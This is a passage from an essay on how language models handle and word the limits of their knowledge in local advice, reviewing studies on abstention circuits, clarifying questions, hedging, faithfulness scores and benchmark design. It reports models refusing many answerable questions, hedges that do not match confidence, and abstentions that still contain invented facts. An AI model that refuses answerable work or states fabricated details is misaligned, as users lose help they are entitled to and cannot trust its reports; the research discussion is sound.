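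In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the unanswerable questions they used had no definite answer, and others came with documents that lacked a necessary passage, like a zoning file without the neighbourhood committee's letter.

Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. The team calculated a margin by taking the highest score among words that begin an answer and subtracting the highest score among words that begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unsure". A positive margin predicts that the model will answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

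The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones, so the models often answered despite having internal information that counted against answering. To find out why, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each network component and tested which ones the decision depended on. In the median model, it depended on 5.2% of them. Components that favoured answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining tended to act later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

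On the test questions, strengthening the late components reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but increased the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models already declined almost a third of answerable questions before this change, so encouraging general caution would make a local assistant less useful.

A small classifier that used the same components raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81% and cut needless refusals to 12.7%. If the test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as these figures suggest, the models would still have answered about 25% of the unanswerable ones. Most of the improvement would therefore have come from answering more questions.

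The study describes how models reach the decision but not why training made them that way, so it is consistent with the argument about grading but doesn't confirm it. It also doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, which make up many of the errors in local advice. A model that rates a neighbourhood by its reputation may have no internal sign of a problem that could be strengthened. Larger models might behave differently, although the classifier also helped with two models of 27 and 35 billion parameters. Nguyen and colleagues add that, in earlier large evaluations, neither greater size nor longer reasoning reliably led models to abstain.

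### Between an answer and a refusal

A model that can't fully answer a local question can usually still answer part of it. When a homeowner asks whether the zoning board will allow her porch, a model may be sure of the legal test and fairly sure that boards approve most applications, but have no information about what her neighbours think. If it applies the threshold for answering to each part separately, it can explain the test and the general pattern and mark the neighbours' views as unknown.

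A model can safely give the general pattern only if it also specifies where the pattern comes from. A 90% approval rate in Boston is useful background for an applicant there but weak evidence about a small town elsewhere. The homeowner also needs to know which missing fact could change the advice, because she may be able to find it quickly.

A conditional answer works better when the missing fact has only two or three possible values. For example, a model might know how often the board grants variances in Bella Vista with and without a letter of opposition from the committee, but not whether the committee has written one about a new application. It could give both rates and let the applicant see which applies to her. She would get an answer without another exchange and understand why she should talk to the committee before the hearing. Conditional answers soon become unwieldy with more unknowns,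 since four yes-or-no facts produce 16 cases.

Sometimes the user is the best available source, and a model that asks her for one observation can get evidence that no search could provide. She can look at the notice on the lamp post, photograph the roof, or say whether the bedroom faces the street. She may not have mentioned these things because she did not know they mattered.

For other facts, the model can name a person who would know and suggest what to ask, because advice to "check with locals" leaves the user to work out both. The question should be about something the person has seen or has on file.

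| Whom to ask | What to ask | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| The planning clerk | Has anyone objected in writing, and are all five members due to attend? | How the members will vote |
| A recent customer of the roofer | Who ran the job, and did the final bill match the quote? | Whether the roof will last |
| A neighbour who works nights | What do you hear when you get home at four? | How much of it reaches the back bedroom |

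The last column matters because users may otherwise treat a well-placed person as an authority on everything. To judge how long a roof will last, the homeowner needs to ask a customer whose roof has been through a few winters, even if the crew has changed since. She also needs to choose that customer herself, because a roofer asked for references will name satisfied customers. Where the town publishes building permits, she can use them to find houses that the firm did not select.

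An assistant that can send email could email the clerk directly. That may save the homeowner time, but it also tells the clerk about a plan she may not want to disclose yet, so the assistant should ask the homeowner before doing so.

A plain refusal is still right in some cases. Referring the user elsewhere won't reliably reveal whether two board members have a private understanding, and a guess could start a damaging rumour. If a model knows only a neighbourhood's reputation, it has no general pattern worth sharing. It can still say which part of the question it is declining and answer the rest.

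### When a question is worth its cost

Every question a model asks delays its answer, and some require the user to do something. Decision theorists weigh this delay and effort against the value of information, which is how much better a person can expect to do by learning something before choosing.

Suppose a woman can rent a flat on a street that might be noisy at night. If the street is quiet, the flat is worth £1,000 more to her than the next-best one. If it is noisy, she will lose £2,000 by moving out early. The model estimates a 70% chance that the street is quiet. Taking the flat is then worth 0.7 × £1,000 − 0.3 × £2,000 = £100 on average, so she should narrowly prefer it.

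The model could suggest that she first spend part of a night outside the building. Assume she would notice a problem on 80% of visits if the street is noisy, and would get a false alarm on 10% of visits if it is quiet. There are two possible results:

- **She hears noise (31% of the time).** The chance that the street really is noisy rises to 77%, and she turns the flat down.
- **She hears nothing (69% of the time).** The chance that it is noisy falls to about 9%, and she takes the flat.

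The visit raises her expected gain by £410, from £100 to 0.63 × £1,000 − 0.06 × £2,000 = £510. Here, 0.63 is the chance that the street is quiet and she hears no noise during the visit, and 0.06 is the chance that the street is noisy but she hears none. The increase is much more than a taxi fare and some lost sleep, but it depends heavily on the model's starting estimate.

| Chance that the street is quiet | Best choice without a visit | Expected gain without a visit | Expected gain with a visit | Value of the visit |
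|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Take the flat | £850 | £850 | £0 |
| 70% | Take the flat | £100 | £510 | £410 |
| 30% | Turn it down | £0 | £0 | £0 |

The visit has value only if its result could change her choice. At 95%, one noisy night would not put her off, and at 30%, one silent night would not persuade her. A poorly calibrated model that gives 95% when the evidence supports only 70% would therefore advise her to skip a visit worth £410.

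Answering a question in the chat takes the user far less time than spending a night outside, but each question makes her more likely to give up. A model should first ask about facts that could make its other questions unnecessary. For example, it might ask whether she will be sleeping there at night, because the visit would be a waste of time if she always works nights. If every likely reply would lead to the same advice, the model can state its assumption and continue without asking.

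The pound figures are invented, and a model won't have a user's real ones. It can still roughly compare its possible replies by predicting how each would change what the user does.

### Getting context from users

People often leave out information a model needs. The best-known evidence is from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2026), which reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a description of a medical situation, decided what kind of care to seek and named conditions that might explain it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine.

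Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in only about a third of cases, compared with 47% for the control group. They were also no better than the control group at choosing the right kind of care. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message contained only part of the relevant information. People also did not always adopt the model's correct suggestions.

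The trial used models released in 2024, so its percentages do not describe current assistants. Participants also acted out a written case, whereas someone asking about her own street may describe it better because she has seen it, or worse because she takes parts of it for granted. But even a more capable model still has to find out what the user has left unsaid. A homeowner may not mention that her house is on a corner plot because she does not know that corner plots have different rules.

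In 2025, *QuestBench*, by Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang, tested models on problems that lacked exactly one necessary fact and had them choose the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only about 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. Some models could solve the complete version of a problem but could not identify what was missing from the incomplete one. Similarly, a model that can explain the variance rules may fail to ask whether the neighbours have objected.

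*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Philippe Laban and colleagues, 2025) compares how models perform when they receive complete instructions at once and when they receive the same instructions in pieces over several messages. Performance was on average 39% lower with gradual instructions across six kinds of task. Models often guessed at the missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then stuck to it. A model asked to recommend a roofer might assume an asphalt roof, suggest a firm, and keep suggesting it after the user mentions slate.

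Laban and colleagues used simulated users, who always supply the next piece of information, which real people may not do. In the Oxford trial, simulated patients did better than human participants and predicted their performance poorly. A test in which a language model plays the resident may therefore overstate how much a clarifying question helps.

These results favour narrow questions. A user can answer "Does the bedroom face the road?" in one word, whereas "Can you tell me more about the street?" requires her to know which details are relevant, and she doesn't. The model can also give a provisional answer alongside the question, so that a user who ignores the question still gets some advice.

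### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the guidance around five values, two of which apply directly to local advice. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Referring the homeowner to the planning clerk serves both values, because it shows that the model lacks the answer and gives the homeowner a way to find it.

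OpenAI (2025) told models to ask clarifying questions where appropriate and listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce harm from mistakes. In August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A question about Houston's zoning board, for example, has a false premise because the city has no such board.

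The October version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section on context. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarises it as telling the model to state its assumption or ask, instead of silently deciding, when something is unclear or sensitive or when an action would be costly. In one example, an agent that automatically pays bills checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed. The section also tells models to distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred. A model giving local advice would therefore not treat its guess about where the user lives as something the user had said.

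In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new text with the old. He approves of the new text's instruction to seek clarification as needed or offer safer alternatives, but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach a model what to do in hard cases. The bank example supports his complaint, since the model should obviously check when a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover and a check takes a moment. It is much less obvious whether to interrupt someone who has casually asked if a street is quiet.

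Anthropic's guidance relies more on judgement. The January text of *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning. It lists knowing the limits of one's expertise among the standards of a good professional, and needless caveats among the signs of excessive caution. For long autonomous tasks, it recognises that waiting for a person causes delays, and suggests finding ways to ask someone a question without stopping, or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It considers a pause most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

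Neither company turns this guidance into a general numerical threshold for answering. That is reasonable, because an error harms some users more than others, but it leaves the model to estimate both that harm and its own confidence. An early version of the Model Spec, from May 2024, did rank the outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking agrees with the threshold rule that a wrong answer is worse than none, but it doesn't specify how much worse, so a model cannot use it to decide whether 70% confidence is enough to answer.

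Published guidelines also describe how developers intend models to behave more than how they do behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. When it tested them against an earlier version of the Spec, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those rates cover the whole document, so a model could score well and still guess at local details, such as which nights the lorries come.

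## How to word the limit, and what readers do with it

A model can mislead a user about a street even when every fact in its answer is right. If a friend tells you that a street is pleasant, you assume she has been there. Linguists call this assumption the acquaintance inference, and a model can lead users to make it without claiming to have visited the street.

### What "pleasant" implies

The philosopher Dilip Ninan (2014) points out in *Taste Predicates and the Acquaintance Inference* that someone who calls lobster rolls tasty suggests that she has tried them. The remark would be odd if she had only heard about them from a friend. Saying that they are *not* tasty also suggests that she has tried them. This is unusual, because most implications disappear when the speaker negates the sentence. For example, telling a driver that there is a petrol station round the corner implies that it is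 open, but that implication disappears if you say there isn't one.

The inference also applies to places. *Day 4*, a lecture on the subject by Korotkova and Anand (2021), quotes the film *Stranger Than Paradise*, in which a character praises Cleveland as a beautiful city with a big, beautiful lake and then admits that he has never been there. "Frightening" works like "beautiful" and "tasty", so a model that writes "the street is pleasant in the evening, but the underpass is frightening after midnight" sounds like someone who has been to both. So does a model that writes "the underpass isn't frightening", so a reassuring answer needs as much support as an alarming one. Plainly factual words don't have this effect, since nobody needs to walk down a street to report its length. "Reliable" is somewhere in between, because a person could judge a roofer's reliability from records, whereas "friendly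 and tidy" suggests that the speaker has hired him.

Linguists disagree about where the inference comes from, which affects whether such an answer is false or only misleading. Ninan first derived it from two principles: speakers should say only what they have grounds for, and people normally learn that food is tasty by trying it. *The Projection Problem for Predicates of Taste* (Ninan 2020) discusses problems with that explanation, and Ninan (2024) defends an expressivist account that relies partly on a theory of what speakers do in asserting something. Kendrick, in *The Acquaintance Inference as Scalar Exhaustification*, argues instead that a sentence calling food tasty logically entails that the speaker has tried it. If Kendrick is right, a model that calls a street pleasant without having experienced it has said something false. On Ninan's first account, the same statement could be true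 but misleading.

These papers are about human speakers, and most users know that a chatbot has never visited the places it describes. When it calls a place "pleasant", they may assume it is reporting the opinion of people who have been there. But the model may have inferred it from house prices and a photograph of trees.

Some expressions cancel the inference that the speaker has first-hand experience. Anand and Korotkova call them obviators in *Acquaintance content and obviation*. For example, someone who has never seen a street can naturally say "Apparently the street is pleasant". A model can do better by naming its source, as in "reviews up to last spring describe the street as pleasant", which credits the experience to the reviewers and dates it. But citations can increase trust even when they give weak support, according to earlier research that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026)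 reviews.

### Four answers about one roofer

Suppose a model has found good reviews of a roofing firm up to last spring and a register entry showing that the firm changed owners in May. It has found nothing about the firm's work since then. The model could word its doubt in four ways.

| Form | What the model writes | What the homeowner learns | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "This firm is reliable. AI can make mistakes, so check important information." | Any answer may be wrong | Whether this answer is more doubtful than others |
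| Numerical probability | "There is a 70% chance that this firm is reliable." | How strong the doubt is | What "reliable" covers, and what would change the figure |
| Verbal hedge | "I'm not certain, but this firm seems reliable." | The model doubts this answer | How much it doubts it, and why |
| Specific gap statement | "Reviews up to last spring are good, but the firm changed hands in May and I found none since. The town's building permits list recent jobs, so you could ask one of those owners how the work went." | Which fact is missing and how to get it | How likely the new owner's work is to be good |

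Readers disagree about what a percentage means, even though it looks like the most precise option. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked, so she wouldn't need to. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) notes that a number does not address where the uncertainty comes from, so even a reader who understands the figure may not know what to do with it.

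Verbal hedges are ambiguous in another way, because they have two uses. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) draws on the linguists George Lakoff, who showed that a hedge can make a category fuzzier, and Fraser, who showed that it can indicate how committed a speaker is to a claim. "The street is probably fairly quiet" does both. A tenant who remembers only "fairly" won't know whether to expect some noise or to doubt the answer.

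The forms can also be combined. For example, a model with good data on what happens to roofing firms after a sale could add a percentage to the gap statement.

### What a hedge does to a reader

Microsoft's design guidance recommends first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…" and warns developers to test them because they can backfire. It cites a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. Of these three, one saw no hedges, one saw some first-person hedges, and one saw some impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but…").

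| Group | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% |

Only the first-person hedges produced a statistically significant gain over unhedged answers. People who saw them still did no better than people who had no AI, though the assistant was wrong half the time, which made this a hard test. The hedges led people to accept fewer wrong answers but also to distrust some correct ones. In an exploratory comparison of the AI's correct answers, people who saw the impersonal version reached the right conclusion 95% of the time when the answer had no hedge and 83% of the time when it had one. With first-person hedges, the drop was only from 92% to 89%.

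In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied how well people can tell from an explanation whether an answer is right. Their 301 participants each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each was correct. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, these readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

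In a second experiment, the team varied both the certainty and the length of the explanations. Readers sensibly trusted "I am not sure" less than "I am somewhat sure". But they also trusted longer explanations more, without getting any better at spotting errors. With GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Similarly, three paragraphs about flashing and underlay could make a homeowner more confident in a roofer, even if they said nothing about the firm.

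Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Readers' estimates were closer to the truth in these cases, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most of them knew little about the subjects. When readers chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

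The contrast with the medical experiment suggests that a hedge is useful when readers have a way to check the answer. Kim's participants could follow links and search the web, and those who saw first-person hedges reported doing their own search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Steyvers's participants mostly had only the explanation and what they already knew. Both experiments used older models, but the results concern readers, who have probably changed less. A homeowner who learns only that the model is unsure about a roofer is more like Steyvers's participants, unless she already knows where to look.

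### Scores, reasons and well-aimed doubts

Newer experiments give less reason to expect numbers to help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half the answers were again wrong. A control group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on the more uncertain words.

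None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 66% without them and 62% to 65% with them. Shading made people agree with the AI more often (73%, compared with 67%). The step-by-step scores made people check less, and they clicked a link on about 32% of questions, down from about 56%. The paper's figures for link clicks are inconsistent, so the fall is more certain than its size. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram of steps was clear enough for people to judge reliability without looking elsewhere. The model was also often overconfident when wrong, so the scores may not have been very informative. If a model explains its doubts about a roofer in detail, readers could likewise rely on that explanation instead of ringing one of the roofer's customers.

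Warren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. The answer was right or wrong, and most versions included a confidence marking, icons showing sources, or both. Markings had little effect. On a five-point scale of how accurate the answer seemed, answers marked high confidence averaged 3.77 and answers marked low confidence averaged 3.62. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of marking no longer made a significant difference to their trust, although on average trust fell further among those who had seen a high-confidence marking.

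One version in that experiment resembles a specific gap statement. Next to the source icons, the chatbot wrote that not many sources listed the same plant-care instructions, and told the reader to double-check with a gardening resource. That gives a reason for doubt and a vague next step. This design was rated highest for giving readers enough information to judge the answer, but ratings across the designs ranged only from 3.34 to 3.50 out of 5. Its 3.50 average also includes people who saw a confident version, with wording such as "Plant experts agree". The experiment didn't measure whether readers then checked anything.

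*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reported larger effects in an experiment that targeted hedges at the AI's mistakes. In it, 210 people watched recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI places it on a board the person can't see. With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of wrong placements and could not tell them from right ones (AUROC 0.50). When the messages described the piece precisely and added a hedge to wrong placements, people accepted only 36% of the wrong ones but still 74% of the right ones.

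The researchers knew which placements were wrong and put the hedges there. When they instead based the hedges on the model's own uncertainty, which barely separated right placements from wrong ones (AUROC about 0.55), people deferred to the hedges but didn't make better decisions. On the Marathi local questions, two models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were right, so hedges based on it would probably be almost as bad at marking the wrong answers. A model can accurately state that its search found no reviews since May even if its confidence is unreliable, because that statement depends on the search results.

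Readers seem to find reasons for doubt more useful than a certainty score alone. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to rely on an AI's verdicts about news claims or do more research. Some saw an explanation of what made the AI uncertain, such as a conflict between two documents. Others saw an explanation of the verdict, or only the verdict and a certainty score. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty* reports that people judged the explanations of uncertainty more helpful than the verdict and score alone. In every condition, they found the underlying evidence most useful. This is a reason to show a homeowner the dated reviews as well as describe them.

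### Warnings that people stop noticing

Another weakness of a general disclaimer is that it appears every time. *Safety Nudges* (2026) cites research in which people paid less attention to computer security warnings, and complied with them less often, as the warnings were repeated. It recommends saving warnings for consequential problems and cutting redundant ones, but adds that only longer trials in normal use can show whether people keep paying attention.

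Direct evidence about AI disclaimers is thin. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short passages of advice that had a disclaimer in small type, in bold or in a banner, or had no disclaimer. Placement made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But they rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, so the question probably didn't measure influence well. One respondent felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. This is only one person's remark, but any wording that makes a model sound modest risks having the same effect.

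Readers will probably take longer to start ignoring a specific statement of what the model doesn't know than a generic disclaimer, because the specific statement changes with the question. That advantage would be lost if a model ended every local answer with "I can't confirm recent changes".

### Whether the words match the confidence

A hedge can guide a reader only if the model uses it when it has less confidence. Researchers call this match faithful expression of uncertainty, and they measure it by comparing two numbers. Confidence is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict the one given. Decisiveness is how likely a reader would think the answer was, judging only from its wording. For a single claim,

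faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model is asked ten times when a bar's terrace closes and answers 11 p.m. six times, so its confidence is 0.6. "The terrace closes at 11 p.m." scores 0.65 if it sounds 95% certain, while "it probably closes at 11 p.m." scores 0.90 if it sounds 70% certain. Another language model usually rates how certain the wording sounds. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that such ratings correlated with people's at 0.88 for short answers.

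To score a whole model, researchers average its answers' scores within each level of confidence, then across the levels. A score of 1 means the model's wording matches its confidence perfectly, and 0.5 means the two are unrelated, according to *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025). A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because the gap between its wording and its confidence is near zero when its confidence is high and near one when it is low. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

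Hedges that models volunteer are also a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% against 40%), so hedges had some value as a warning, but their AUROC was only 0.56. Some questions in the study lacked necessary context, such as a question about "the zoning board" that didn't name a town. Of the models' 471 attempted answers to such questions, 52% were wrong, and only 27 (5.7%) first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. That count came from a search for set phrases, so it may be too low, but it suggests that models seldom volunteer what specific information they lack when they answer.

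Training may reward models for sounding cautious, whether or not they are uncertain. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined pairs of answers that GPT-4V had rated for use in training. Where the two answers were similar in length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), by contrast, summarises earlier research in which models favoured decisiveness and hedged little. Either pattern could produce hedging that doesn't match the model's confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* credits Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which trains models on suitably hedged answers, with improving the match.

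Perfect faithfulness would not make a local answer trustworthy. A model that judges a neighbourhood by its reputation may give the same answer every time, and it would then score well for faithfulness by stating that answer firmly.

### The case against hedging

One objection to hedges is that they can lead readers to doubt useful general knowledge. If a model begins "I'm not sure" and then explains both the hardship test for a variance and the likely views of the neighbours, a homeowner may doubt the legal explanation too, although the model has good grounds for it. The impersonal hedges in the medical experiment similarly discouraged some people from accepting right answers.

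Another objection is that hedges shift the blame to the user. If the roof leaks, the developer can point to a line that told the user to check. A few of Kim's participants suspected this, and one wrote that the system expressed uncertainty to absolve itself of responsibility. A gap statement also gives the user work to do. That seems fair when the user is better placed to do it, for example by talking to a recent customer, but much less fair when the assistant could have found the missing information with one more search.

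People who saw first-person hedges in the medical experiment were also less willing to rely on the system in future (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges), and one called it "very non-committal". That system hedged often and its hedges were poorly targeted, so the result doesn't show that people resent every admission of ignorance. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence* cites an argument by Yona and colleagues that people can trust a system with imperfect knowledge if it is honest about its uncertainty.

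A specific gap statement answers much of this. The one about the roofer takes 38 words, lets the homeowner weigh the good reviews fairly, and includes a next step. But naming one gap, unlike hedging vaguely, may suggest that the model has checked everything else. A homeowner who hears only about the change of owner may assume that the firm's insurance is in order. Listing every unchecked fact would bring back the long, cautious answer that people dislike, so the model has to pick the gap most likely to change the homeowner's decision. The model must also have done the search it describes, because "I found none since" is false if it never looked.

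None of these experiments tested local advice that names the specific things the model doesn't know. The case for naming them rests on reasoning and on studies of puzzles, houseplants, medical questions and news claims. None of the studies shows whether a homeowner who needs a roof repaired will ask a recent customer after reading that she should.

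## How to test whether a model signals its limits well

When a model says it doesn't know something, that helps a homeowner only if the model says so at the right time, which we need to test. Gao and colleagues could mark answers about US counties because every question had a published answer. Tacit knowledge is harder to test because nobody has written down the correct answers.

Testers can sometimes judge a signal without knowing the answer. If a user asks which members of a zoning board have a private understanding, and the model replies that public records would not show it, the tester only needs to know whether that is true of the records. But the tester needs to know the answer to mark "the street is probably quiet", or to confirm that a model was right to answer without a hedge.

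### Substitutes for an answer key

A resident panel, a group of people with first-hand knowledge of a place, can supply some of the facts to test against. If 17 of 20 people on a street report that a lorry wakes them at four, a tester can treat the lorry as a fact. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) used a similar group to test health chatbots in India. Fifteen speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam wrote 810 questions from their own lives. One was about what to do when older relatives insist on breastfeeding straight after birth and the hospital's doctors prevent it. Because many of the questions had no single right answer, the team wrote no reference answers and had 23 native speakers, including 12 of the question writers, rate the chatbots' replies.

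Agreement among panel members is weaker evidence when they share a source of error, such as a fear that keeps them all away from the same corner. Agreement about the lorry is stronger evidence because each resident heard it separately.

A model's local advice can be checked against later outcomes, such as how the board votes or whether the roof leaks, without relying on anyone's opinion of the advice. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (Zambrano, Contet and colleagues, 2025) compares models' picks with residents' votes on public projects in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 3 to pick the most popular projects from each list. The picks were close to random, and got worse when the models also received the previous campaign's winners. A more elaborate method, which retrieved past voting data and predicted each project's votes,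 did about as well as standard statistical models, so the poor result came partly from how the researchers had first asked.

An outcome test needs to compare the model with a forecaster who knows only the average. *EAST BOSTON*, a page on a personal website, counts 127 zoning appeals in that neighbourhood since the start of 2017. The board approved 91% of them, so a model could be right that often by always predicting approval. Outcomes can also take years to appear, as when a roof leaks only after two winters.

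### Things that do not exist

If a tester invents a roofing firm, any description a model gives of its work is false. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) applies this idea to 62,411 invented terms, events and other names. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real names to make new ones, such as "Delta Air train crash", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. An AI judge then decided whether each model's reply abstained or treated the invented thing as real.

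Six small open models treated an invented thing as real in 33.4% of replies when asked what it meant, and in 16.2% when asked whether it existed. The first wording presupposes that the thing exists, as most local questions do. For example, a homeowner who asks whether a firm is reliable assumes that the firm exists. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer commercial model, showed the same pattern on a subset of invented terms, with error rates of 41.6% for meaning and 6.3% for existence.

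The models that most often declined to answer questions about invented things also tended to decline more questions about well-known real ones, so part of their success came from general caution. A model that declined every question about roofers would score well on a test made up only of invented firms.

Invented items seem to indicate how models handle obscure real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented things correlated at 0.78 with those on rare things and at 0.31 with those on common things. But the method for confirming that something does not exist suits technical terms better than small businesses, because a real roofer may never have appeared in those 3.4 billion documents. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used web searches to check invented names such as "Dornwick Plateau", but a search could also miss a firm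 that gets all its work by word of mouth. A tester who invents a roofer should check the company register and ask a local builders' merchant.

Testers also need to check the rest of a response in which a model admits ignorance. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstentions and found invented information elsewhere in 11 of them. One model wrote that it knew of no well-documented Delta Air train crash, then described a derailment near Atlanta's airport that had not happened as stated. Web search often helped commercial assistants abstain, probably because it returned nothing. A search for a real firm with little documentation would return a few pages, which might lead an assistant to answer.

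### Building the test

The full test described here is only a proposal. Researchers have tried most of its parts separately, usually on subjects other than local advice.

The tester starts with questions that differ only in the place. Curran, Sporne and colleagues did this for law in *Place Matters* (2025). They took 100 problems from an online advice forum, such as a landlord not returning a deposit, and removed every detail that revealed the location. They asked three models from late 2024 which law applied in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Lawyers on the team found errors, including minor ones, in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney.

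The same question can still be harder in one place than another. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles and 78 for London, partly because California gathers much of its law into a few large codes. Error rates can also vary by law within a city, so a city should not get a single score. Among the Sydney answers, errors appeared in 39% of those that cited a national employment law and in all 32 that cited the state's tenancy law.

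In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) made a similar comparison between 304 neighbourhoods in five US cities. They asked five models for restaurants and checked the names against a database. On average, 31.1% of the names matched no real local restaurant. The rate was still 24.3% for GPT-6 Luna and 23.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and giving GPT-6 Luna web search reduced it significantly in only two of the five cities. Unmatched names were more common where restaurants had fewer visits and online reviews. Some of these names may belong to real restaurants missing from the database, but when the models had to choose from a list of real ones, the rate fell to almost zero. A test of signalling would also measure whether a model warns users more often in the neighbourhoods where it invents more restaurants.

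The next set of questions keeps the place the same and changes only whether the fact is documented. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) describes 800 pairs of questions. Each pair has one answerable and one unanswerable question about the same paragraph, so subject and style do not reveal which is which. For a zoning case, the tester could give a model the full file, including the neighbourhood committee's letter, and ask whether the committee has objected. In the second version, the tester would remove the letter and ask the same question. Supplying the file ensures that the model has the information it needs to answer the first version.

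Delays in publishing public records also let a tester ask a model the same question before and after the answer is online. Henrico County, in Virginia, posts its zoning board's minutes about four to six weeks after each meeting. Until then, everyone who attended knows how the board voted, but a model may have no way to find out. A tester could ask about the vote a week after the meeting and again once the minutes are posted. The tester would need to check that no newspaper or video had revealed the result earlier.

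Residents then add questions that an outsider would not think of. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a set of questions written by native annotators about facts that usually only locals know, such as what a small white room at Peking University is for. A second annotator checked each question. The team excluded questions that models or search engines could easily answer. This suits a test of knowledge, but a test of signalling also needs questions the model can answer, because otherwise a model that always hedges gets full marks. The team also asked for timeless facts with objective answers, which excludes recent changes such as a foreman leaving. A local test should include easy questions and questions whose answers change, with a date on each.

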